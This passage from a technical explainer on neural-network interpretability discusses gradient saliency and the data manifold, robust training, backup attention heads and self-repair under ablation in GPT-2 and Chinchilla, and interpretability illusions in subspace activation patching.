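| Over 45° | 10–20% | 18% |
| Over 60° | 5–15% | 6% |

The figures are close to those for random directions, so they are little evidence that training aligned the gradients with the surface. Majdandzic and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the learned functions largely align with it. Larger random starting weights led to larger angles, which fits Melamed and colleagues' explanation.

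More recent evidence concerns how classifiers behave far from the data. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 classifier was at least 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. The resulting images had an effective dimension of about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photos of one class. Much of this high dimension may come from the starting noise, since uniform noise already has an effective dimension of 3,072. But across 18 networks, the dimension was lower for those that were harder to fool with small changes, which the noise does not explain. Even for the most robust network, the dimension was far above that of real photos. The experiment shows that ordinary training does little to constrain a classifier away from real photos, though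 it did not measure gradients at the photos themselves.

### Robust training

*Adversarial training* trains a network on images altered slightly to make it fail. In the digit experiment, it raised the average alignment of the gradients from 0.31 to 0.68, and it improved alignment on the other datasets too.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains why making a network less sensitive to noise off the surface the data lie on is the same as aligning its gradient with that surface. For very small random noise, the change in the output is the dot product of the gradient and the noise. The share of the squared change that comes from noise off the surface therefore equals the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the surface.

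Penalising large gradients shrinks both the part of the gradient along the data surface and the part pointing off it. The network needs the first part to tell classes apart, but shrinking the second does not reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks were more sensitive to noise off the surface than along it. As Srinivas and colleagues strengthened the robust training, sensitivity off the surface fell first, and sensitivity along it fell only later, together with accuracy. The gradients looked most like real image structure at an intermediate strength.

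*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for two-layer networks. With enough data and neurons, and ever smaller alterations to the inputs, a close relative of adversarial training selects from the most accurate classifiers one that combines small gradients with low complexity. The theorem assumes that data can occur everywhere in the input region, so it does not cover data on a thin surface. It still supports the idea that robust training determines properties of a classifier that accuracy does not determine. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, training with small alterations left accuracy about the same but made the gradients smaller and sparser.

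The sparsity of the maps depends on which alterations the training allows. If each pixel can change by up to a fixed amount, the training penalises the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which favours maps with many zeros. Limiting the overall length of the alteration instead did not make the maps sparser. A map may therefore look clean partly because of the type of attack used in training. Robust training also produces a different network, whose maps cannot explain a network already in use.

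### Projecting onto the data surface

A researcher can remove the part of an existing network's gradient that lies off the surface. For DNA, this takes one line of code that subtracts the average of the four derivatives at each position. The differences between the derivatives stay the same, and only these matter when one base replaces another. Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on artificial sequences in which they knew the relevant patterns, and it consistently brought the maps closer to the truth. This is better evidence that the discarded part was noise than a user's preference for the corrected maps.

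Images are harder because nobody knows the surface they lie on. An autoencoder with few dimensions produces blurred or simplified images, while the best generative models of the kind Bordt and colleagues used need almost as many dimensions as there are pixel values. When the number of dimensions k is close to the number of pixel values d, projection removes almost nothing, so even a random vector scores close to 1.

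Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can also be used to estimate the tangent space. *Landing with the Score* (2025) proves that the derivative of an ideal model's denoising step approaches the projection onto the tangent space as the noise goes to zero. *GeoEdit* (2026) generates many slight variations of an image and takes the main directions in which they differ, which avoids computing the derivative, and it bounds the error. These methods were developed for optimisation and image editing, not interpretability, and their guarantees depend on how well the diffusion model has learned the surface.

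Even an exact projection would leave some irrelevant pixels in the map. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish the parts of an image that carry information about the class from the parts that merely vary, such as the background behind a cat or dog. Changing the background can produce another natural image, so the projection keeps that part of the gradient.

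## Backup attention heads and self-repair after ablation

If a network has redundancy, ablation can fail as a test of whether the network needs a component. We can predict how it fails from a truth table, before looking at any network. This can happen even though ablation seems a more direct test than a gradient, since ablation removes the whole component and a gradient describes the effect of a very small change.

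### Removal and restoration

Suppose components A and B can each carry the information needed for the right answer. Researchers can test A in two ways, both of them forms of activation patching. *Removal*, or noising, starts from a normal run and overwrites A with its value from a run on a corrupted prompt, such as one about a different landmark. *Restoration*, or denoising, starts from the corrupted run and overwrites A with its value from the normal run. In the table, 1 means that the network gives the right answer:

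| Run | Either A or B is enough (OR) | Both are needed (AND) | B works only when A is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A restored | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B restored | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the OR gate, removing one component at a time suggests that neither matters, although removing both makes the answer wrong. Restoration finds both components, because restoring either one is enough to correct the answer. In the AND gate, removal finds both components and restoration finds neither.

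This happens because removing A and restoring B leave the network in the same state, with A off and B on. Removal compares that state with the normal run, while restoration compares it with the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda describe removal as testing whether a component is necessary and restoration as testing whether it is sufficient.

The last column shows a true backup, B, which is idle as long as A works. Restoration misses B because it copies B's value from the normal run, where B is idle. Backup heads therefore resemble OR gates only to the extent that they are already active in the normal run. To find an idle backup, a researcher has to remove A and then test B.

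Most automatic circuit searches judge components by the effect of removing them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that these searches cannot recover complete OR gates, in which either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce the output. A search that removes components one at a time discards A, because B still produces the output. It then keeps B, which has become essential, and so recovers only half of the gate. Searches that use gradients to estimate each component's effect separately miss both.

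Chen and colleagues address this by searching with both restoration and removal and comparing the results. Connections found only by restoration belong to OR gates, and those found only by removal belong to AND gates. Connections found by both make separate contributions that add up. The two searches have to be equally strict, or some of these additive connections end up in the wrong group. In the language models they tested, OR gates typically joined several backup paths for the same function.

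### Name movers and their backups

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described the best-known backup attention heads in a language model. The paper studied how GPT-2 small performs one narrow task, *indirect object identification* (IOI), in which the model should complete a prompt like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". It measured performance by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. This difference averaged 3.56 and was positive for 99.3% of the sentences.

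"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass this information to the *name mover heads*, which then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number gives the layer and the second the head. Two *negative name mover heads*, 10.7 and 11.10, instead lower the score of "Mary".

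Many heads in the circuit did much the same work as others, so Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to look for more heads that could do their job. They replaced each name mover's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names, which kept the grammatical information but removed the information about which name to choose. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then looked for the heads that most directly influenced the output after the ablation, and called the top eight *backup name mover heads*.

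The eight backup heads behaved differently from one another before the ablation. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, one attended more to the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues thought training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but more likely to produce parts that look redundant on a narrow subset of the training text. The backup heads are therefore spare capacity for this task, but not necessarily for the model as a whole.

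The backups also exposed a weakness in the usual check on a circuit, which is whether the circuit alone performs as well as the whole model. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full circuit came within only 0.46. Researchers therefore cannot use this check to detect that a circuit is missing the backups.

Wang and colleagues added a test of *completeness*, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the model and checks whether the two still agree. Testing every subset of the 26 heads would take about 67 million comparisons, so they sampled. They found no large disagreement when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was incomplete even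 with the backup heads included.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one layer at a time by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

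They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer while all other layers stay the same. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when ablating the layer also affects the layers that follow. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can disrupt later layers too.

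The later layers were making up for part of the loss, an effect researchers call *self-repair*. For example, when McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads of layer 18, those of layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this response after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

When a layer in the middle of the network was ablated, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some attention layers raised the answer's score more than before, and some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. After an ablation at layer 23 of 32, the MLP layers produced almost all of the compensation. Because the 70% figure combines both effects, it does not measure how much backup the network has.

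The two processes affect ablation results differently. Suppose a head raises the answer's logit by 1, and a later MLP layer responds by lowering it by 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the MLP layer's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses this example to explain what it calls *anti-erasure*. The paper counts the missing 0.7 as self-repair, but 0.3 is also the head's net contribution after the MLP layer's response, so in this case the direct effect of 1 overstates the head's effect on the logit.

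Suppose ablating an attention head lowers a logit by 0.3. The head may have been contributing 1, with a backup head making up 0.7 after the ablation, in which case the ablation understates the first head's role. Alternatively, a later component may have been erasing 0.7 of the head's contribution of 1, leaving a net effect of 0.3. A single ablation cannot distinguish the two cases. Unlike backup, erasure does not require spare capacity.

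### Copy suppression

The negative name movers in the IOI circuit are an example of erasure by attention heads. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads, 10.7, across GPT-2 small's training text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. For example, in "All's fair in love and", it lowers the score of a second "love", which helps the model predict "war". This behaviour, called *copy suppression*, accounted for about 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

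In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so the negative heads suppress it. Ablating the name movers removes this suppression. McDougall and colleagues calculated how much each later head's contribution rose after the ablation and attributed 39% of the self-repair to the two negative heads.

When the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to it more and the backup heads attend to it less. Ablating the name movers therefore makes the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more.

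McDougall and colleagues also tried to find which part of the name movers' output controls this response. When they edited only the component along the direction that raises the score of "Mary", most backup heads hardly responded. Something else in the output must control those heads, but the experiments did not identify it.

### Partial and noisy repair in ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads, where McGrath and colleagues had removed whole layers, and they used ordinary text rather than narrow tasks such as IOI and the factual prompts. They tested models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and LLaMA. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

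Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the model overcompensated and did better without the head. Some heads in Pythia-410M had large direct effects that were not clearly related to the damage from ablating them. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism or simple rule was unlikely to explain self-repair.

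Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation step, which involves no backup at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length. If an ablation shortens the stream, the model divides by a smaller number S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. The change in the right token's logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

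where ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation shortens the stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. A 2% change in scale has compensated for more than half of the loss.

Geometry predicts this effect for zero ablation. Two unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, and if a head's output is orthogonal to the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the stream, by Pythagoras's theorem. If the output is one fifth as long as the rest, the stream is √1.04, or about 1.02, times as long before ablation as after. Some ablations instead replace the output with an activation from another text. If the replacement is equally long and orthogonal to the rest, the stream gets shorter only if the original output was aligned with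 the rest.

The measurements fit this reasoning. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Zeroing the head's output reduced the norm of the residual stream on all of these tokens, and replacing it with the head's output from another input did so on 91%. Rushing and Nanda suggest that components often agree on the answer, which would explain why the head's output aligns with the rest of the stream.

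Across models, the normalisation step made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values at 0 and 100%. They also measured it on the tokens where each head mattered most, which is where its output is most likely to align with the rest of the stream. The share is smaller in the IOI task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) held the normalisation scale fixed and found that the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance.

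A few neurons account for much of the remaining self-repair. On over 40% of the tokens tested in LLaMA-7B, after one late head was ablated, the most helpful of the last MLP layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect on its own. Such neurons usually work by anti-erasure. There is no overall figure for their share, because many other neurons shift slightly in both directions and largely cancel out, so the contributions of the top few can add up to more than the total.

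The neurons that contribute to self-repair also differ between texts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens. A researcher therefore can't remove self-repair by disabling a fixed set of neurons.

Because the repair is usually partial, important heads still tend to stand out. Rushing and Nanda point out that circuit analysis only requires identifying which components matter, and that a few matter far more than the rest. The risk of missing a component is greater for borderline components and for narrow tasks like IOI, where the repair can be almost complete.

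### Removing the primary heads first

Gong and colleagues turned the discovery of the backup heads into a general procedure. They choose a set of primary heads, then measure the effect of ablating each remaining head, first in the intact model and again with the primary heads removed. The head's score is the increase in effect between the two measurements. In the last column of the truth table, removing B has no effect while A is present but breaks the answer once A is gone, so B scores 1, while a component that never matters scores 0.

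No score calculated separately for each component from the intact model can always find backups. The proof constructs an idle backup and an irrelevant component with the same activation, gradient and ablation effect. The two differ only after the primary component is ablated.

Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name mover heads from GPT-2 small reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together. Gong and colleagues' score ranked the eight known backups near the top of the other 141 heads, with an AUROC of 0.94, while the best ranking based on the intact model reached 0.67. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an AUROC of only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

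The high AUROC is less impressive because Wang and colleagues also identified the backup heads by their influence after the name movers were removed. A direct version of their criterion scores 0.97. The new score has the advantage of not requiring knowledge of the right answer.

A second experiment provides independent evidence that the eight highest-scoring heads carry much of the repair. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held these eight heads at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead, although the random result varied widely.

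The evidence beyond IOI is weaker. In 12 tests on other groups of heads and prompts, the score usually agreed with the measured repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other language models, adding the selected heads to a circuit for repeated text improved the circuit more than adding random heads did. In three of the eight, however, adding the next most obvious heads of the same type worked at least as well as adding the selected heads.

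### A switch or a steady response

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that a backup head's response is already present in the intact model, although the word "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails. The paper points out that an ablation shows only two states, with the signal present and with it gone, so ablation cannot distinguish a switch from a steady response.

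They therefore changed the signal gradually. For each pair of IOI sentences with the names exchanged, they set the output of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 to values between the two sentences. A strength λ of 1 is the normal output, 0 is the midpoint, and −1 is the output for the other sentence. They then fitted a straight line to each later head's contribution:

contribution = own + γλ

A negative γ means the head contributes more to the right answer as the name movers' signal weakens. If the head responds steadily, the points lie along the line, but if it switches on, its contribution stays flat and then rises.

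The responses of seven of the ten heads in later layers fit a line with a negative slope γ. Head 10.7, the copy suppression head, had the steepest slope at −0.89, followed by a backup head at −0.13. Two other heads hardly responded. Negative head 11.10 had a curved response, which became a straight line when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled head 10.7.

This is good evidence against one sharp switch that operates at the same strength in every sentence, but weaker evidence against switches in general. The lines fit averages over 300 sentence pairs, and an average could rise smoothly even if each sentence had a switch at a different strength. In a larger experiment on judging statements true or false, Ahmad and colleagues found that a slightly curved line predicted new measurements better than a straight one. They also accept that some components may respond only after an ablation.

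Gong and colleagues' measurements support the idea that the backup heads are partly active all along. The eight heads' direct contribution was 0.57 in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers were removed. Ahmad and colleagues call every component with a negative γ a *counterweight*, but the word suits the backup heads less well than head 10.7, because the backups as a group already supported the right name before the ablation.

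The same experiment suggests that some of the noise in measured self-repair may come from the ablation itself. Replacing a head's output with its average leaves a different signal strength in each sentence. For head 9.6, the average lay outside the range between the two natural values in 40% of sentence pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. Using an activation from a random sentence is even less controlled, since it may leave the signal almost unchanged or reverse it. Nobody has yet tested how much of the variation in ordinary text comes from the ablation.

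Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict which components would respond most. For heads in the IOI circuit, the size of γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with how closely the name movers' output directions matched the weights that control where each head attends. This prediction requires the trained weights, though not an ablation, so it is not an argument made in advance.

### What the argument predicted and why repair arises

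The OR-gate argument shows only that removing one component at a time will miss redundancy if a network has it. Spare capacity makes redundancy possible, but does not imply that training will produce it. A simple argument suggests that it won't, because training optimizes a network's predictions when all its parts work, so a component that matters only after an ablation should bring no benefit. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect surprising for this reason, since it protects the model from something that never happens in normal use and seems to waste parameters.

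Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from *dropout*, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that the rest learns to work without them. This would explain self-repair, because the network would have been trained under something like ablation. But Chinchilla also shows self-repair, and DeepMind trained it without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair. It may still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2.

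The best test would be to train the same model with and without dropout, which none of these studies did. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, but it was weaker than in GPT-2. The Pythia models also use separate matrices for input and output tokens, while GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both, so dropout may not have caused the difference.

McGrath and colleagues proposed that training might occasionally break a component by accident, which would favor networks that can compensate for the loss. They presented this "natural dropout" as a conjecture, without evidence that such accidents happen.

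*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) shows that a network can become robust to damaged inputs without encountering them in training. Small transformers trained on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8 often still predicted the right continuation after some of the numbers were replaced. This robustness has an obvious source in the data, since a few intact neighbours are enough to reveal the pattern. After further training on moderately damaged sequences, the models were still right half the time with 90% of positions damaged, up from 40%. Dropout might play a similar role in self-repair, strengthening something that would have developed anyway. This is only an analogy, however, because Garg and Beck treat recovery from damaged inputs and recovery after ablation as separate problems.

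Ablation isn't needed to explain why a model develops erasure if the components responsible are useful in the intact model. Head 10.7 reduces the model's errors on ordinary text and its overconfidence, which most other heads increase. McDougall and colleagues do not claim to know why the head develops, but both effects would be useful even if no one ever ablated a name mover.

Rushing and Nanda discuss the *iterative inference hypothesis* as a possible explanation for backup heads. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a provisional answer, and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. Several heads may then be able to correct the same error, and once one has corrected it, the later ones don't need to. If an ablation disables the first head, the error remains and a later head corrects it. The later heads would still be useful without ablation, because they would correct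 the error themselves on other inputs.

Three observations support this. On more varied text, the backup heads sometimes move names in the intact model. They also start moving names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read, though this intervention skips every component in between and so takes the model far from normal operation. Some heads contribute less when researchers add a copy of their output to their input.

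In a preliminary result, *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of name mover 9.9 increased steadily during further training on IOI, until its behaviour changed abruptly. The training may have caused more heads to perform the task, although the result concerns a single head.

The hypothesis does not cover every head. Rushing and Nanda saw little sign of self-repair for heads that attend to the previous token, or for *induction heads*, which continue a repeated sequence. They suggest the model may need these basic operations on almost every input and so have dedicated heads for them. Other operations, such as stopping the name movers from attending to "John", may take too many steps for several layers to perform independently.

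## Patching a direction that the network does not use

Patching can make a direction seem important when the network does not use it, whereas redundancy can make ablation miss a component that the network does use. The patching error requires a null space and a direction that could affect the output but does not normally vary. There are good reasons to expect both in the MLP layers of a transformer.

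### Patching along a learned direction

Activation patching usually replaces a component's whole activation, which changes every feature in it. If a feature is a direction, a researcher can use *subspace patching* to replace only the part of the activation along that direction. Suppose prompts A and B produce the activations a and b, and v is a direction of length 1. Patching from A into B along v gives

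b + (v·a − v·b)·v

The new activation has A's value along v and B's values in every direction perpendicular to v. For example, patching from (5, 2) into (1, 7) along the first axis gives (5, 7).

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns which direction to patch. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about a variable the network computes, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence. The hypothesis predicts how the answer should change if that variable took its value from another prompt. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the direction v by gradient descent until patching along v produces the predicted answers as often as possible. Researchers then measure how often the patch produces the predicted answer on new prompts, a score called *interchange intervention accuracy*.

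The search tests only the network's output, so any direction that produces the right answers passes, whether or not the network normally uses it.

### Two ineffective directions that work together

A patch along v can change the output only if the activations differ along v and moving along v affects the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that v can meet both conditions by combining two directions that each meet only one.

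The first is a *disconnected* direction n, which varies with the input but lies in the null space of everything that follows. The second is a *dormant* direction d, which could change the output but has the same value on all ordinary inputs. Patching along either one alone does nothing. Now suppose n and d are at right angles, both have length 1, and v is (n + d)/√2. Since a and b have the same value along d, they differ along v only because of n:

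v·a − v·b = (n·a − n·b)/√2

The patch adds this amount times v to the activation. If W is the matrix that follows, Wn is zero, so W's output changes by

½ · (n·a − n·b) · Wd

The variation along n, which normally has no effect, has moved the activation along d, which does have an effect. If v mixes the two directions at another angle α, the factor ½ becomes cos α · sin α. This product is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for the strongest effect should find a roughly equal mix of the two directions.

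Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three linear neurons. The weights from the input x to the neurons are (1, 0, 1), and the weights from the neurons to the output are (0, 2, 1). The hidden activation is therefore (x, 0, x) and the output is x. The first neuron is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. The table shows what happens when we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

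| Direction patched | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second combined, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last two patches have the same effect on the output, but the combined patch leaves the third neuron at 1. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch succeeds without changing the part of the network that carried the signal.

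In this small network, however, the choice of which direction to call illusory is arbitrary, as an appendix to the paper acknowledges. We can rotate the axes of the hidden space without changing what the network computes. After one such rotation, the combined direction carries the signal, a second axis is disconnected (it has no effect on the output), and a third is dormant (it never varies). The original third neuron is a mix of the disconnected and dormant axes, so it becomes the "illusory" direction.

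Makelov and colleagues reply that a transformer's components provide natural boundaries. In their real examples, a similar rotation would have to mix the neurons of an MLP layer with the residual stream that bypasses it. They argue that attention heads and MLP layers do different kinds of work, so mixing them would give a worse explanation.

### Why idle MLP layers should contain such directions

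Suppose one component writes a binary feature to the residual stream along a direction u, and a later component reads it. An MLP layer between them takes no part in the task. Makelov and colleagues assume that the feature's two values remain separate along u in every layer between the two components, and that swapping the value along u has the same effect as changing the feature in the input. They argue that the MLP layer probably contains both directions needed for the illusion.

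The dormant direction comes from the layer's output matrix. If this matrix has full rank, some combination of neurons writes along u. This combination is dormant because the layer takes no part in the task and so does not normally write the feature along u.

The disconnected direction comes from the layer's input. The layer reads the residual stream, so its neurons can respond to the feature even if the layer's output does not depend on that feature. The output matrix has a large null space, so the neurons' activations can vary with the feature along many directions without changing the output.

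The size of the null space is known before training, but the other steps depend on the trained weights. Makelov and colleagues found that almost all the singular values of GPT-2 small's MLP matrices were well away from zero, which confirms the full rank. They also had to check that the feature survives the layer's non-linearity, so they compared the geometry of the activations before and after it, counting only the part in the null space. A linear relation explained at least about 80% of the variance in every layer except the first. They proved that if the relation were exact, two groups that a hyperplane separates before the non-linearity would remain separable after it.

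In another test, the researchers added or subtracted a random direction in the residual stream and trained a classifier to tell from the neurons whether the direction had been added or subtracted. The classifier was 87% accurate when the change was 1% of the length of the residual stream vector, and 99.6% accurate when it was 10%. Even an arbitrary feature therefore tends to be detectable from the neurons.

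The argument shows that such directions are likely, but not how large their effects will be. The size of the effects depends on how much the activations vary in the null space and how strongly the neurons can write along u.

### Name order in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the IOI task, in which GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 write information about the order of the names to the residual stream, and the name movers use it to find the right name. The layer 8 MLP lies between these four heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it.

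DAS learned one direction for name order among the neurons of this MLP layer and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Makelov and colleagues then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names. The test prompts used a new sentence template and new names, objects and places. A successful patch should make the model choose the wrong name, so they measured the average reduction in the logit difference. A reduction of 100% removes the preference for the right name, and a larger one reverses it:

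| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same without its null-space part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Only its null-space part | 0 | 0.0 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same without its null-space part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
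| Only its null-space part | 13.9 | 0.4 |

Removing the null-space part of the learned MLP direction eliminated most of the direction's effect, although that part has no effect on its own. Patching the whole layer slightly helped the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found that, along the direction that the name movers read, the layer's output normally depended only weakly on name order, but depended on it strongly after patching the learned direction.

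The learned direction also has roughly the predicted proportions. Its null-space part has length 0.65 and the rest has length 0.75, compared with 0.71 each for an equal mix. A random direction would typically have 0.87 in the null space and 0.50 outside it.

The residual stream needed a different definition of the null space, because every direction in it can affect at least one later head. The null space here was the set of directions that do not affect where the three name movers attend. Removing the learned direction's component in this null space hardly weakened its effect. The learned direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention was most sensitive, compared with about 0.04 for random directions. Only the heads already known to write name order wrote noticeably different values along the learned direction for the two orders.

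Makelov and colleagues therefore consider the residual-stream direction faithful to the model's computation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching this direction, too, has a larger effect than patching the whole activation.

One explanation for the difference between the two locations is that the residual stream is a bottleneck. It contains everything that earlier layers wrote at the last position, so the name-order signal must pass through the patch. The signal can bypass an MLP layer, which leaves that layer's own capacity to write the signal unused.

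The result also holds when more than one direction is patched. Patching 100 directions in the MLP layer gave a 62% reduction, which fell to 17% when the researchers split each direction into its two parts and patched all the parts as independent directions. The same split did not weaken the effect in the residual stream (190% before and 200% after).

The most informative control used an MLP layer with random weights. Makelov and colleagues scaled the weights so that the layer's output was as long as the trained layer's, then trained DAS on its neurons. They kept the trained layer in the model and added only the change that patching caused in the random layer's output. DAS found a direction with a larger effect than the direction it had found in the trained layer. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so its result is a null baseline for DAS. The trained layer's effect does not exceed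 this baseline, so the 46.7% is no evidence that training gave the layer a role in the task.

### Facts and fact editing

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts. They used 40 pairs of facts, such as the cities where the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are. For each pair, they used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that could be patched to make the model give the second fact's answer to a question about the first. These patches often worked, but failed when the researchers removed the direction's null-space part or patched the whole layer instead.

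This bears on *rank-one editing*, which changes a fact by replacing an MLP layer's output matrix W with W + p·qᵀ, where p and q are vectors. For an activation x, the edit adds (q·x)·p to the layer's output. Meng and colleagues used such edits in a method called ROME, and researchers could take its success as evidence that the edited layer stores the fact. Hase and colleagues later found that the method also works in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

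Patching from activation a into activation b along a direction v changes the layer's output by (v·a − v·b)·Wv. If p is this change and q is any vector with q·b = 1, adding pqᵀ to the weights W gives the same output for b as the patch. The edit applies at every position in the text and the patch at only one, but Makelov and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference to the predictions.

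They also showed that a patch-like intervention can closely approximate ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35. The approximation again depends on the null space. Without its null-space part, the intervention achieved less than 0.1% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

An edit is supposed to change the model, so it can legitimately use a dormant direction. But if every idle MLP layer between two communicating components contains a suitable direction, a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer stored the original fact.

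### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, objected to the word "illusion". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) argues that removing the null-space part is a bad test because it also rejects directions that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. Its example is the third neuron of the small network, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the null-space part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching with this vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the original effect.

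This figure depends on the length of the remaining vector. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, the patch keeps its full effect. The same is true of the combined direction, which would keep 40% without rescaling. Rescaling therefore removes the reported loss, although Wu and colleagues suggest in a footnote that it would make the problem worse.

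The test still fails in this network because it cannot distinguish the two directions. The network has only one output, so only one direction is orthogonal to the null space, and removing the null-space part of either candidate leaves that same direction. The real MLP layer has 768 dimensions outside the null space, so the test can be more informative there.

Wu and colleagues' general point would hold without the 20% figure. Earlier layers determine how the activations vary, and later weights determine the null space. The directions in which activations vary need not be at right angles to the null space, so a direction that the network uses can have a large null-space part. Failing the test is therefore a reason to suspect that a direction is illusory, but not proof.

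They also consider the experimental evidence weak. Patching the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the answers, while they often see accuracies around 85% in their own work with DAS. They would have treated 4% as a failure to find anything. They also show that a reduction in logit difference can be misleading. With only two options, a patch that lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.505 to 0.5025 roughly halves the logit difference but hardly changes the model's behaviour.

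That example is a poor match for the IOI result, because GPT-2 usually favours the right name by a wide margin in this task. A typical logit difference of 3.5 means odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, and reducing that difference by 46.7% still leaves odds of about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that four heads write the name-order signal and three main heads read it, so a single component could contribute a lot without flipping the answer. The effect is real, but anyone who required high accuracy would have rejected this direction.

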